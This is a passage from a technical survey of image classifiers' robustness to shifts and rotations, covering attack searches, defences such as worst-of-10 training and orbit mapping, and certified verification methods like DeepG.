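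They also propose a remedy that works on any trained network. A fixed rule scores every 140-pixel window inside the 224-pixel picture, and the network classifies only the highest-scoring one. When the picture shifts, the same window usually still scores highest, so the network receives identical input. If the highest-scoring window is equally likely to be at any position, the chance that it stays the same under every one-pixel shift is at least (83/87)², or 91%. With DINOv2 and a random scoring rule, the worst one-pixel shift changed 1.3% of labels instead of 6.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.66%. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts.

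Vision transformers are also sensitive to shifts. A standard one cuts the picture into squares, often 16 pixels wide, and adds a code for each square's position, so a one-pixel shift changes what each square contains. *Alias-Free ViT* modifies XCiT, a transformer that already downsamples in several small steps instead of one large one. Before each step, the modified network filters out detail that is too fine for the coarser grid. It applies its nonlinear functions at a higher resolution, then filters the result and scales it back down. It also drops the position codes.

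The remaining part is attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different places. XCiT calculates its attention weights by multiplying two feature channels position by position and adding the products. If both channels shift together with wraparound, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so the weights don't change. The paper uses Fourier transforms to extend this to fractional shifts.

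The table gives accuracy in per cent under wraparound shifts. "Adaptive" means Chaman and Dokmanić's method, in which the content determines which values the network keeps.

| Network | Unaltered | Worst whole-pixel shift, up to 6 pixels | Worst half-pixel step, up to 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |
| XCiT-Nano, adaptive | 68.4 | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5 | 69.9 | 69.5 |
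| XCiT-Small | 82.0 | 70.9 | 71.3 |
| XCiT-Small, adaptive | 81.3 | 81.3 | 78.2 |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8 | 81.3 | 81.1 |

Searching over whole-pixel shifts has a success rate of 28% on the unmodified nano network and 14% on the unmodified small one. A random shift changes the label on 16% and 9% of pictures, respectively.

*Alias-Free ViT* then compares XCiT-Small with three other designs under more realistic shifts. CvT-13 is a transformer with convolutional layers, Swin-T restricts attention to local windows, and ViT-Base is the standard design. ViT-Base loses the most accuracy when a crop moves by up to 6 pixels within a larger photograph, but it does better than unmodified XCiT, Swin-T and CvT-13 when the picture moves by fractions of a pixel, up to one pixel in total, with bilinear interpolation. The alias-free network comes first in both tests, but training it took 487 hours,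 compared with 69 for the unmodified XCiT-Small.

### Large vision models in 2025 and 2026

Several recent studies of large models report average accuracy over a fixed set of transformations, which can be much higher than worst-case accuracy. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) tests classifiers on pictures in eight orientations, 45 degrees apart. Its method turns each picture to a more familiar pose before classification. On ImageNet with CLIP, the method outperformed an earlier one of this type by up to 11%. In one comparison, accuracy on rotated pictures was between 72% and 73.2%. If that is an average over the eight orientations, then at an average of 72% the worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from zero, if every picture failed in at least one orientation, to 72%, if the same pictures failed in all of them.

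ImageNet-P, a standard test set that Gupta and Passerone (2025) describe in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, contains sequences in which a picture changes gradually. The changes include shifts, rotations and slight changes of viewpoint. The test uses the same sequences for every network, so it also doesn't search for the transformation that most harms a particular network's performance.

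Zeng and colleagues' 2026 tests of the model Jev included a search for each picture. Adding the search exposed far more geometric failures than fixed transformations alone, so the gap between fixed tests and searches persists in at least this newer model.

In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how edits to a picture change its embedding. They applied nine kinds of edit, such as compression, blur and changes in brightness, at five strengths each, to pictures given to six versions of CLIP and DINOv2. For each picture, they measured the smallest ball that contains all the resulting embeddings. The average accuracy of a classifier built on the embeddings fell roughly linearly as the size of this ball increased. That would make embedding changes a useful warning sign, but the relationship may not hold for rotations and shifts,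 which were not among the nine edits. The closest edit was an elastic distortion.

A shift may change an embedding because the embedding records where things are. In *What DINO Saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a patch's position from its features, using microscope images of materials that look much the same everywhere. With DINOv2, a linear formula explained at least 80% of the variation in position. They also found this bias in DINOv3, but much less of it in CLIP.

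A classifier can ignore such positional information, which might help explain why DINOv2's nearest pictures change so much more often than its labels. This can't be the whole explanation, because Shifman and Weiss found the same gap in OpenCLIP and in both ordinary convolutional networks.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave models the different task of identifying whether a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. On 300 photographs, GPT-4o was right 99% of the time at 0 degrees, 69% at 90, 93% at 180 and 19% at 270. None of the models tested, including GPT-5, could reliably tell 90 from 270 degrees. People averaged over 97% accuracy on a smaller set of photographs.

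These results are weak evidence about label changes, because a model can recognise a dog at every angle without being able to identify the photograph's orientation. An exactly invariant model would fail RotBench, since it gives the same output for all four orientations. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), which tests ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, also studies whether models can reason about rotation, not whether their labels stay the same when an image is rotated.

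### What can distort a failure rate

**Lost content and borders.** Engstrom and colleagues checked whether cut-off content caused the failures by training and testing new networks on the black canvas described earlier, which keeps the whole picture visible. The table compares the attack success rates, in per cent, for ordinary training.

| Data and setting | Shift | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
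| CIFAR10, usual | 28.6 | 73.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR10, black canvas | 9.2 | 86.5 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet, usual | 20.5 | 40.8 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 61.9 | 67.6 | 79.1 |

Engstrom and colleagues conclude that lost content does not cause the drop in accuracy. The combined results support this, since the success rate stays above 90% on CIFAR10 and rises on ImageNet. But for shifts alone on CIFAR10, the canvas removed about two thirds of the failures, so lost content or new black edges probably matter there.

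Another CIFAR10 experiment filled the gaps with a mirror image of the nearby content. A network trained on rotated and shifted pictures with black borders had a worst-case accuracy of 59.87% with black borders and 40.55% with mirrored ones. A network trained with mirrored borders had 53.95% with mirrored borders and 41.46% with black ones. Both networks' robustness to the movement therefore depended partly on the border used in training. Training on a mixture of the two gave 56.95% with black borders and 52.60% with mirrored ones.

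Small differences in these results deserve caution. For the ordinary CIFAR10 network with black borders, the mirroring experiment gives a worst-case accuracy of 8.08%, but the main experiment gives 2.80% for what appears to be the same test. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which is larger than the 2.7-point difference between black and mirrored borders for that network.

**Interpolation blur.** Every version of the padding experiments interpolates, so they cannot separate the effect of a rotation from the effect of the blur it introduces. Whole-pixel shifts need no interpolation. When Azulay and Weiss move a shrunken photograph across a black background this way, its pixel values stay exactly the same and the label still changes, so blur isn't necessary for a failure. For rotations, one could blur the upright picture by a similar amount and check whether its label changes too.

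**Grid spacing.** *Alias-Free ViT* provides an example of a grid that misses failures. The adaptive network gives the same output for any two wraparound shifts that differ by whole pixels, so the 169 shifts on a grid of half-pixel steps include only four distinct cases: no fractional shift, half a pixel along one axis, half a pixel along the other, or both. Its accuracy of 78.2% on that grid is therefore the worst of four results, and the paper predicts lower accuracy for shifts by arbitrary fractions.

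Widening the search range never lowers the worst-case failure rate, but the average may hardly change. In Shifman and Weiss's experiment with ResNet-50, increasing the maximum shift from one pixel to nine raised the share of labels changed by the worst shift from 13.6% to 30.2%, while the share changed by a random shift rose only from 5.5% to 8.4%. Unmodified XCiT seems slightly more accurate on the half-pixel grid than on the whole-pixel grid because the half-pixel grid, though finer, reaches only 3 pixels instead of 6.

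**Ambiguous labels.** If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa, a label change from "dog" to "sofa" may not be much of a mistake. A small movement can also switch the label between two breeds that the network found about equally likely. To check for near-ties, Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original label changed. For the PyTorch ResNet-50, the average change was 4 percentage points with the moving square and 8.6 on the black background. These averages include the pictures whose label stayed the same, so near-ties are unlikely to explain most of the label changes on the black background.

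The failure rate also depends on the choice of classes. *Alias-Free ViT* reports that random whole-pixel shifts changed 1.6% of the labels predicted by an unmodified XCiT-Small on CIFAR10 and 12.6% on CIFAR100, after the same pretraining. The two datasets contain similar small photographs, but CIFAR100 has 100 classes instead of 10.

### Figures that cannot be compared

Under one-pixel shifts, ResNet-50 changes its label on 13.6% of pictures and DINOv2 on 6.6%, about a twofold improvement. The 59% success rate for ResNet-50 on ImageNet comes from a search that allowed rotations of 30 degrees and shifts of 24 pixels, so comparing it with DINOv2's 6.6% would overstate the improvement as ninefold.

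The studies also use different denominators. Engstrom and colleagues compute their success rate only over pictures that the network first classified correctly. Azulay and Weiss, like Shifman and Weiss, count any change of label, even from one wrong label to another. Networks' predictions tend to have lower confidence on pictures they misclassify, so including those pictures probably raises the rate.

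Classification methods can differ even within one table. Shifman and Weiss trained a linear classifier on DINOv2's embeddings, but for OpenCLIP they compared each picture's embedding with those of labelled pictures. Some of OpenCLIP's label changes may come from that method, so its higher rate (14.6%, against 13.6% for ResNet-50) doesn't show that it is less stable.

Wraparound shifts form another separate group, because a network can be perfectly stable under them and still fail when new content enters at the edge. The design of the network in *Alias-Free Convnets* guarantees unchanged output under wraparound shifts, but when Shifman and Weiss tested it, the worst one-pixel shift of the window changed its label on 2.7% of pictures.

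## Training and design that remove failures along the orbit

When a network was trained on randomly rotated and shifted pictures, a grid search still found failures for 35% of the CIFAR10 pictures and 50% of the ImageNet pictures that the network had initially classified correctly. Stronger remedies change the training further or adjust each picture before the network classifies it.

A fair test attacks the complete system. If a program straightens pictures before classifying them, the search has to send every rotated copy through the straightening step too. Replaying rotations that fooled the bare network shows only whether the old failures survive, and can miss new ones that straightening creates.

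### Training on the worst of ten

Engstrom and colleagues apply the worst-of-10 search during training. Whenever a picture comes up, the program draws ten transformations from the search range, runs the network on all ten results and updates the weights using only the one with the highest loss. This approximates the problem

minimise, over the network's weights, the average over all pictures of max L(T(x; δu, δv, θ), y).

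Finding the maximum with a grid would make training hundreds of times slower. With ten random candidates, each update takes ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long. ManiFool fine-tuning uses the same principle but finds its training pictures by gradient search.

The table gives accuracy and attack success rates in per cent, with the worst case taken over the usual grid of 775 transformations.

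| Data | Training | Unaltered | Worst on the grid | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 92.62 | 2.80 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR10 | Augmented | 90.02 | 58.90 | 34.6 |
| CIFAR10 | Worst-of-10 | 91.34 | 69.17 | 24.3 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96 | 31.42 | 58.6 |
| ImageNet | Augmented | 65.96 | 32.90 | 50.1 |
| ImageNet | Worst-of-10 | 76.14 | 52.76 | 30.7 |

On ImageNet, augmentation lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by ten points. Worst-of-10 training avoids this loss, and nearly all of its benefit is against rotations. Accuracy under the worst rotation rises from 44.98% to 61.06%, while accuracy under the worst shift rises only from 60.42% to 61.18%.

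Training on a wider range, with rotations up to 40 degrees and shifts up to 13% of the image size, raised worst-case accuracy within the original range to 71.15% on CIFAR10 but lowered it to 50.23% on ImageNet.

In these tests the trained network is the whole system, and the grid search is far more thorough than the ten random draws used in training. The results therefore directly measure the failures that remain after training, except those between grid points. When Yang and colleagues tested a similarly trained CIFAR10 network on 7,500 transformations instead of 775, its accuracy fell from 70.35% to 68.28%.

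The choice of search method matters much more than the finer grid. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on transformations found by gradient steps. Its accuracy was 89.87% under the gradient attack but 69.74% under grid search, so testing it only with the method used in training would have missed most of the failures.

### Voting over random transformations

Random transformations do much less harm than the worst one, so Engstrom and colleagues also tried a majority vote. They classify a small number of random copies of the input image, each rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and return the most common label. This works with any trained network but multiplies the running time by the number of copies.

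Suppose a network misclassifies a picture only when it leans by 23 to 25 degrees, and an attacker submits it at 24. The copies then lean by 9 to 39 degrees, so most fall outside the failing interval and outvote the rest.

The table compares accuracy in per cent for a single prediction and for a vote. "Wider" means training on the 40-degree range.

| Network | Unaltered, single | Unaltered, vote | Worst, single | Worst, vote |
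|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.6 | 80.4 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR10, augmented | 90.0 | 92.7 | 58.9 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR10, worst-of-10 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 69.2 | 77.3 |
| CIFAR10, worst-of-10, wider | 91.0 | 93.4 | 71.2 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 73.2 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0 | 72.4 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet, worst-of-10, wider | 74.6 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 56.2 |

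Voting's effect on accuracy for unaltered pictures depends on how well the network handles tilted ones. The ordinary CIFAR10 network loses 12 points because it classifies most of the copies less accurately than the original. The CIFAR10 networks trained on transformed pictures gain at least two points. On ImageNet, the worst-of-10 networks lose a little over one point.

Voting helps more after training on the wider range. If an attacker rotates an image by 30 degrees, the copies used for voting can be rotated by up to 45 degrees, well outside the 30-degree training range.

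It is less clear how the attacker searched here, because the paper describes the procedure only briefly. On MNIST, voting lowered the ordinary network's worst-case accuracy from 26.02% to 18.80%, which suggests that the grid search ran against the vote and found failures that the vote had created.

The vote's outcome is also random, so an attacker can resubmit the same picture until the vote is wrong. Suppose 40% of the possible copies of a rotated picture get the same wrong label and the rest get the right one. A vote among 11 copies is then wrong about 25% of the time, and at least one of ten submissions gets a wrong answer about 94% of the time. A thorough search would therefore have to test each transformation several times.

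### Penalising different outputs

Worst-of-10 training compares each transformed picture with the correct label. Yang and colleagues add a penalty that compares the network's outputs on two versions of the same picture. In its basic form, training minimises the average over all pictures of

L(f(x), y) + λ · max D(f(x′), f(x)),

where x′ ranges over the transformed copies of x, D measures the difference between the two outputs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In another version, the first term uses the transformed copy instead of the original.

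One choice for D is the squared distance between the two lists of scores. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ p′_j ln(p′_j / p_j),

where p_j and p′_j are the probabilities that the network gives label j on the original and the copy. Suppose a network gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, but 0.6 and 0.4 after a rotation. The label hasn't changed, but the penalty is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31. Training therefore begins to correct the drop before it becomes a boundary crossing. The penalty ignores the correct label, so a classifier that gave every picture the same output would reduce it to zero. Only the first term rules that out.

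The supporting theory assumes unlimited data. It divides all pictures into separate sets of transformed copies and assumes that training can choose any function that is constant on each set. The first theorem states that every function with the lowest possible worst-case loss is constant on these sets, so restricting training to invariant functions sacrifices nothing. If a function gives different outputs within a set, the attacker can choose the worst of them. Replacing them all with the single output that has the lowest average loss cannot make the worst case worse. (Strictly, "every" is too strong, because adding the same number to all the scores for one copy changes neither its label nor its cross-entropy loss.)

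The second theorem also assumes that the true label doesn't depend on which copy in a set one sees. Under this assumption, a function that minimizes worst-case loss also minimizes ordinary loss, so accuracy on unaltered pictures and robustness along the orbit don't conflict.

Both results require separate sets, but the ranges in an actual search overlap. If a function had to be constant within 30 degrees of every picture, and pictures occurred at every angle, it would give the same output at 0 and 30 degrees, at 30 and 60, and so on around the circle. It would then have to give a 6 and a 9 the same label. The theory avoids this by including only the poses that occur in the data, but that set of poses isn't available to the training program.

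Yang and colleagues tested the penalty on CIFAR10 and SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, worst | CIFAR10, unaltered | CIFAR10, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.48 | 18.85 | 92.11 | 9.52 |
| Random rotations and shifts | 93.97 | 82.60 | 89.93 | 58.29 |
| Worst-of-10 | 96.03 | 90.35 | 91.76 | 71.17 |
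| One random copy, KL penalty | 96.16 | 90.69 | 89.33 | 73.50 |
| Worst-of-10, KL penalty | 96.13 | 92.71 | 90.41 | 77.47 |
| Gradient search, KL penalty | 96.14 | 92.42 | 89.98 | 78.93 |

Adding the KL penalty to worst-of-10 training removes 22% of the remaining worst-case errors on CIFAR10 and 24% on SVHN. Training with the penalty on a single randomly transformed copy of each picture does at least as well as worst-of-10 training without it, and takes much less computation.

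Accuracy on unaltered pictures rises on SVHN and falls on CIFAR10. The theory may explain this difference, because the theorem concerns only poses that the data contain. House numbers appear at many angles in the original SVHN photographs. CIFAR10 photographs are mostly upright, so a CIFAR10 network has to learn poses that are rare in the unaltered test pictures.

The penalty is used only during training, so the grid search attacks the complete system, as it does with worst-of-10 training. The finer grid lowered the accuracy of a network trained with a similar penalty by only 1.3 points. Yang and colleagues chose the λ with the best worst-case accuracy on the test pictures, which makes the results look slightly too good. But a wide range of λ values beat training without the penalty, so this choice can't account for most of the gain.

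They also tested a network whose layers are equivariant to quarter turns, shifts and mirroring. Its worst-case accuracy on CIFAR10 was 16.85% without rotated training images and 71.64% with them, which was still below that of an ordinary network trained with the penalty. Equivariance to quarter turns thus gave little protection against rotations of up to 30 degrees.

### Turning every picture to one standard pose

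Another approach is to undo the transformation before classification. Yang and colleagues trained one network to estimate how far a picture had moved, used the estimate to move it back, and then classified it with a second network. This gave a worst-case accuracy of 44.88% on CIFAR10. In a second test, they subtracted the estimate from the true transformation and applied only the remainder to the original picture, which avoided transforming it twice. Accuracy rose to 83.05%. A system in use can't do this because it receives only the transformed picture, so the accuracy of the complete defence is 44.88%.

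*A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues, 2022) replaces the learned estimate with a fixed rule that selects one picture from each orbit. If the rule selects the same picture for every input in an orbit, any network that classifies the selected picture is invariant, however it was trained.

For rotations, the rule uses the brightness gradient ∇u, which points in the direction in which the picture gets brighter fastest. The program averages this gradient over two circles around the centre, with radii of 0.05 and 0.4 times the image width. It then turns the picture until the average points in a fixed direction. The angle α to undo satisfies

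(cos α, sin α) = ∫_Z ∇u(z) dz / ‖∫_Z ∇u(z) dz‖,

where Z stands for the two circles. If the average gradient is (3, 4), then α is 53.1 degrees. If someone first turns the picture by another 20 degrees, the average gradient turns with it, α becomes 73.1 degrees, and the program arrives at the same picture as before. The circles matter because a rotation about the centre maps each of them onto itself.

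The rule fails when the average gradient is zero and is unreliable when it is small. Suppose blur and interpolation add an error of (0.04, −0.03). This error would turn an average gradient of (3, 4) by about half a degree, but one of (0.03, 0.04) by 45 degrees. Gandikota and colleagues rotated CIFAR10 pictures in one-degree steps and recorded the pose the program produced each time. The standard deviation of this pose was below 10 degrees for 78% of the pictures and below 4 degrees for 44%.

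The standard pose need not be upright, and two cars may face different ways in theirs. The network therefore has to recognise objects in many orientations, which may explain the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR10 in per cent. The worst case is taken over rotations through the full circle in one-degree steps, without shifts, so these figures are not comparable with those above.

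| Method | Unaltered | Average rotation | Worst rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.98 | 40.06 | 1.31 |
| Random rotations in training | 85.54 | 75.99 | 44.71 |
| Worst-of-10 | 69.32 | 68.54 | 50.21 |
| Worst-of-10, KL penalty | 72.28 | 70.29 | 51.05 |
| Orbit mapping | 87.99 | 84.12 | 68.60 |
| Orbit mapping, random rotations | 85.40 | 81.82 | 71.09 |
| The same, pooling over quarter turns | 90.47 | 87.92 | 80.07 |

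Pooling runs the network on four copies of the input, a quarter turn apart, and combines their features. Orbit mapping hardly slows training. One pass through the data took 18.6 seconds with it, compared with 18.1 for ordinary training and 72.1 for worst-of-10.

On photographs of birds, orbit mapping raised worst-case accuracy from 8.07% to 58.80% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 77.41% to 71.19%. On pictures of skin lesions, which have no natural upright pose, it raised worst-case accuracy from 82.52% to 87.96% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by only half a percentage point.

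With orbit mapping, worst-case accuracy would equal accuracy on unaltered images if images were continuous. The remaining gap arises mainly because real images are made of pixels, and its size depends on how the attacker interpolates. Without rotated training images, worst-case accuracy is 74.49% for bicubic interpolation, which uses 16 neighbouring pixels, 68.60% for bilinear, and 34.57% for nearest-neighbour, which copies the closest pixel and leaves jagged edges. An attacker who could choose both the angle and the interpolation would therefore reduce accuracy to 34.57% or lower. Adding rotated training images raises the nearest-neighbour figure to 66.22%.

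Three-dimensional point clouds can be rotated without interpolation. Gandikota and colleagues aligned each cloud with the directions in which its points spread most. With this alignment, PointNet, a network for point clouds, had an accuracy of 75.36% on unaltered clouds, on average over rotations, and under the worst-case rotation. Without it, PointNet's accuracy was 85.31% on unaltered clouds and 0.26% in the worst case.

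All these tests send the rotated input through the whole system, including the pose rule, so they attack the complete defence within the orbit. They don't include an attacker who changes pixels to mislead the rule. Gandikota and colleagues found the chosen pose fairly stable under random Gaussian noise, but coordinated changes can shift it more. For example, a faint brightness ramp from −8/255 at one edge of the picture to +8/255 at the other stays within the usual ℓ∞ limit and adds a gradient of 16/255 per image width everywhere. If the picture's own average gradient is weaker and points the opposite way, the ramp reverses the average and the program turns the picture upside down.

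### Choosing the most typical view

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* introduces FoCAL, which uses large pretrained models to score how familiar a picture looks in each pose, with lower scores for more familiar pictures. To handle rotations, it turns the input picture to eight angles, 45 degrees apart, and passes the version with the lowest score to the classifier, which needs no retraining.

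The score is a weighted sum of two parts. The first uses CLIP to measure how well the picture matches each class name. It equals α times the average match minus β times the best match, where α and β are adjustable weights, so a picture scores low when one name fits it much better than the others. The second uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained to remove noise. The program adds noise to the picture and measures how badly the model estimates the added noise, on the assumption that the error is smaller for familiar pictures.

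The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. "Rotated" means each picture was turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees, and "known angle" means that rotation was then undone exactly, except for the corners lost in turning.

| Classifier | Upright | Upright, FoCAL | Rotated | Rotated, FoCAL | Rotated, known angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 62.4 | 70.8 |
| Vision transformer | 79.4 | 72.7 | 58.8 | 71.2 | 77.4 |
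| CLIP | 77.1 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

CLIP gains 6.9 points on rotated pictures, out of a possible 8.3, and loses 1.9 on upright ones. The other two classifiers gain more on rotated pictures but lose 6.7 and 8.9 points on upright ones, presumably because the program sometimes turns a picture that was already upright.

The test runs rotated pictures through the complete system but draws each orientation at random, so 73.9% is an average accuracy, not a worst-case one. If FoCAL made CLIP exactly invariant to the eight orientations, its accuracy on rotated pictures would equal the 75.2% on upright ones. The 1.3-point gap shows that some predictions still change. These changes could affect well over 1.3% of the pictures, because new errors and new correct answers partly cancel out.

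The eight-way version also does little about the small rotations that most searches in this field use. Turning a picture by 45 degrees gives the program the same eight candidates, apart from blur and lost corners. But if an upright picture is turned by 20 degrees, the candidates lean by 20, 65, 110 degrees and so on, with the last leaning 25 degrees the other way. The candidate closest to upright is the input itself, so even a perfect score would leave the 20-degree tilt in place.

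The program can also search a continuous range by Bayesian optimisation, which typically finds a good candidate after 50 to 100 evaluations. The paper uses this for changes in colour and camera position. Because CLIP and Stable Diffusion are publicly available, an attacker could compute the same scores and look for a tilt or a small pixel change that makes the program select a bad candidate.

The method is slow. The paper gives the cost as

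N × (C_transform + C_energy + C_inference),

where N is the number of candidates and the three terms are the costs of transforming, scoring and classifying one picture. Stable Diffusion usually needs 5 to 10 noise levels per candidate, so eight orientations require 40 to 80 runs of that model even with one noise sample per level. A preliminary shortcut compares the input's score with those of copies turned by 90 degrees either way. It recognised whether a picture was upright 95% of the time, so a program could skip the full search for many pictures.

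### Larger transformations and changes off the orbit

Each of these remedies covers a chosen set of transformations. Worst-of-10 training and the penalty of Yang and colleagues can remove crossings between 0 and 30 degrees without preventing one at 35. Gandikota and colleagues trained PointNet on point clouds shifted by up to 0.1 and tested it on shifts of up to 10. In the worst case, it misclassified every shape.

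Orbit mapping handles every rotation angle, but only for rotations about the centre. Shifting the image moves different content under the two circles and can change the chosen pose. The alias-free transformer described earlier, by contrast, is designed for shifts but not rotations.

Widening the range eventually makes the classifier ignore differences that matter, such as the one between a 6 and a 9.

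Removing crossings on the orbit also does not remove those beside it, as the pixel attacks on equivariant networks showed. Even changing the interpolation method can expose such failures. Gandikota and colleagues trained a worst-of-10 network on rotations with bilinear interpolation. Its worst-case accuracy was 50.21% when tested with bilinear interpolation, but 36.95% with nearest-neighbour interpolation at the same angles.

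## Proving that no failure exists within a range

A grid search that finds no failure has checked only 775 versions of a picture, and none of the versions in between. If a search range contains finitely many pictures, checking them all and finding no failure proves that none exists in that range. Whole-pixel wraparound shifts produce finitely many pictures. So do rotations with nearest-neighbour interpolation, because each pixel copies one original pixel, and which one it copies changes at only finitely many angles. With bilinear interpolation, however, the picture changes continuously with the angle, so a proof has to cover the gaps between the tested angles.

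### From a grid to a proof

Suppose the margin changes by at most L per degree, where L is called a Lipschitz constant. If the grid points are h degrees apart, every angle lies within h/2 of a grid point, so the margin there is at least the margin at that grid point minus Lh/2. If every grid margin exceeds Lh/2, the margin is positive throughout the range and the label never changes. With L = 0.5 and h = 2, the threshold is 0.5.

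A grid margin below the threshold doesn't mean the classifier fails. If two neighbouring grid points have margins a and b, the margin between them is at least (a + b − Lh)/2. For margins of 0.3 and 0.9 this bound is 0.1, so the classifier can't fail between those points. For two margins of 0.3 the bound is −0.2, so the program has to test more angles between them.

With several parameters, the threshold is the sum of their allowances. The grid of Engstrom and colleagues has a spacing of 2 degrees and 1.5 pixels. If the margin can change by 0.5 per degree and by 1 per pixel along each axis, the threshold is 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 2. The horse photograph's margin is 1.8 before any transformation, which is already below this threshold. Using a quarter of the spacing would lower the threshold to 0.5 but require about 64 times as many points.

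The hard part is finding L. The steepest slope between tested angles cannot serve as L, because the margin may change faster somewhere else. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* that computing the smallest valid constant for a network is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance gives a safe value, but it is usually far too high. For example, ten layers that can each double a distance give a factor of 1,024, even if no picture causes the maximum stretch in all ten.

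### Enclosing all the transformed pictures

DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies the Lipschitz argument to the pixel values instead of the margin. How fast a pixel value can change during a rotation is much easier to bound than how fast a network's output can. DeepG needs the picture, the range and the network's weights. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it constructs its bounds. For a rotation, the whole procedure is:

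1. Cut the range into pieces, for example 1 degree wide. Within each piece, rotate the picture to a number of sample angles and record the value of every pixel.
2. For each pixel, find the straight line that stays on or below all the sampled values with the smallest average gap. Find a second line above them in the same way.
3. Bound how fast the gap between the pixel value and each line can change, and move the lines apart until they hold between the samples too.
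4. Pass these bounds through the network layer by layer. This gives a lower limit on the correct label's score and an upper limit on every other score. If the lower limit is above all the upper ones, the label is correct throughout the piece.

Suppose a piece is 2 degrees wide and the program divides it into four parts of 0.5 degrees. At the midpoints of the parts, a pixel value lies 0.02, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 above the lower line, and this gap changes by at most 0.08 per degree. Between a midpoint and the end of its part, the gap can shrink by at most 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02. Where the gap is only 0.01, the pixel value could therefore dip 0.01 below the line, so the program lowers the line by 0.01.

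Step 4 adds more slack because many network layers replace negative values with zero. If the input to this operation can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the graph of its output bends at zero. Straight lines that enclose the graph must also enclose points that aren't on it, and this slack carries over into the next layer.

The method builds a set of pictures that contains every rotated copy in the range and many others that no rotation produces. If the network labels the whole set correctly, the proof is complete and doesn't depend on chance. If the limits on the scores for different classes overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may come from a real failure or from the extra pictures.

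Sloping lines capture how pixels change together. Suppose two pixel values both equal 0.5 + 0.1t as t runs from −1 to 1, so their difference is always zero. Separate intervals show only that each value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which allows a difference of up to 0.2. Lines within 0.01 of the true values limit the difference to 0.02. Lines therefore give much tighter limits for a network that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels, as most do.

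Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, enclose each pixel value more closely, with two lines below and two above. They then use a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, which can represent the bent lines inside the network exactly but may take very long. On 50 MNIST digits, without splitting the range, the extra lines raised the share of digits certified for a two-layer convolutional network from 20% to 48% for rotations up to 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for small shifts. The average time per digit in the rotation test fell from 1,447 to 1,044 seconds, because tighter limits often settle a case sooner.

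Their verifier also reports counterexamples, but some may not be real. For the smallest network, the second pair of lines raised the certified share under shear from 20% to 26% and lowered the share with a counterexample from 80% to 74%. A certified digit can't have a true counterexample, so if both runs used the same digits, at least three of the 40 counterexamples found with single lines were pictures that no shear produces.

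Cohen and colleagues reimplemented DeepG's mathematics for graphics processors in a program called Super-DeepG. An optimal line in step 2 must touch at least one sampled value, so Super-DeepG finds the best line through each sample and keeps the best overall. In step 3, it checks all the parts at once, whereas DeepG repeatedly splits the most doubtful part. The table compares the methods on the first 100 MNIST test digits for rotations up to 30 degrees. The network has four layers and classifies 98 of the unrotated digits correctly.

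| Method | Width of each piece | Digits certified | Seconds per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 6° | 86 | 48.4 |
| Batten and colleagues | 6° | 91 | 28.3 |
| Super-DeepG | 6° | 86 | 0.13 |
| DeepG | 1° | 98 | 210.7 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 98 | 0.40 |

With 6-degree pieces, the closer enclosure of Batten and colleagues certifies five more digits. Cutting the range into 1-degree pieces gains twelve, leaving none undecided among the digits the network first classified correctly. Super-DeepG's speed-up of more than 500 times is partly due to hardware, because it ran on a GPU and DeepG ran on a CPU.

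Dividing the range into smaller pieces does not always let a method certify more pictures. FGV, a fast method from 2022, encloses each step of the rotation formula separately and uses intervals instead of lines. On a CIFAR10 network without training for geometric certification, it certified 23% of pictures for rotations up to 10 degrees. Reducing the pieces from 0.00002 to 0.000002 degrees took ten times as long and certified no more. Cohen and colleagues certified 65% on the same network with 1-degree pieces. On a network trained specifically for FGV, both methods certified about 63% of pictures and took about a second per picture, so training can make up for a loose enclosure.

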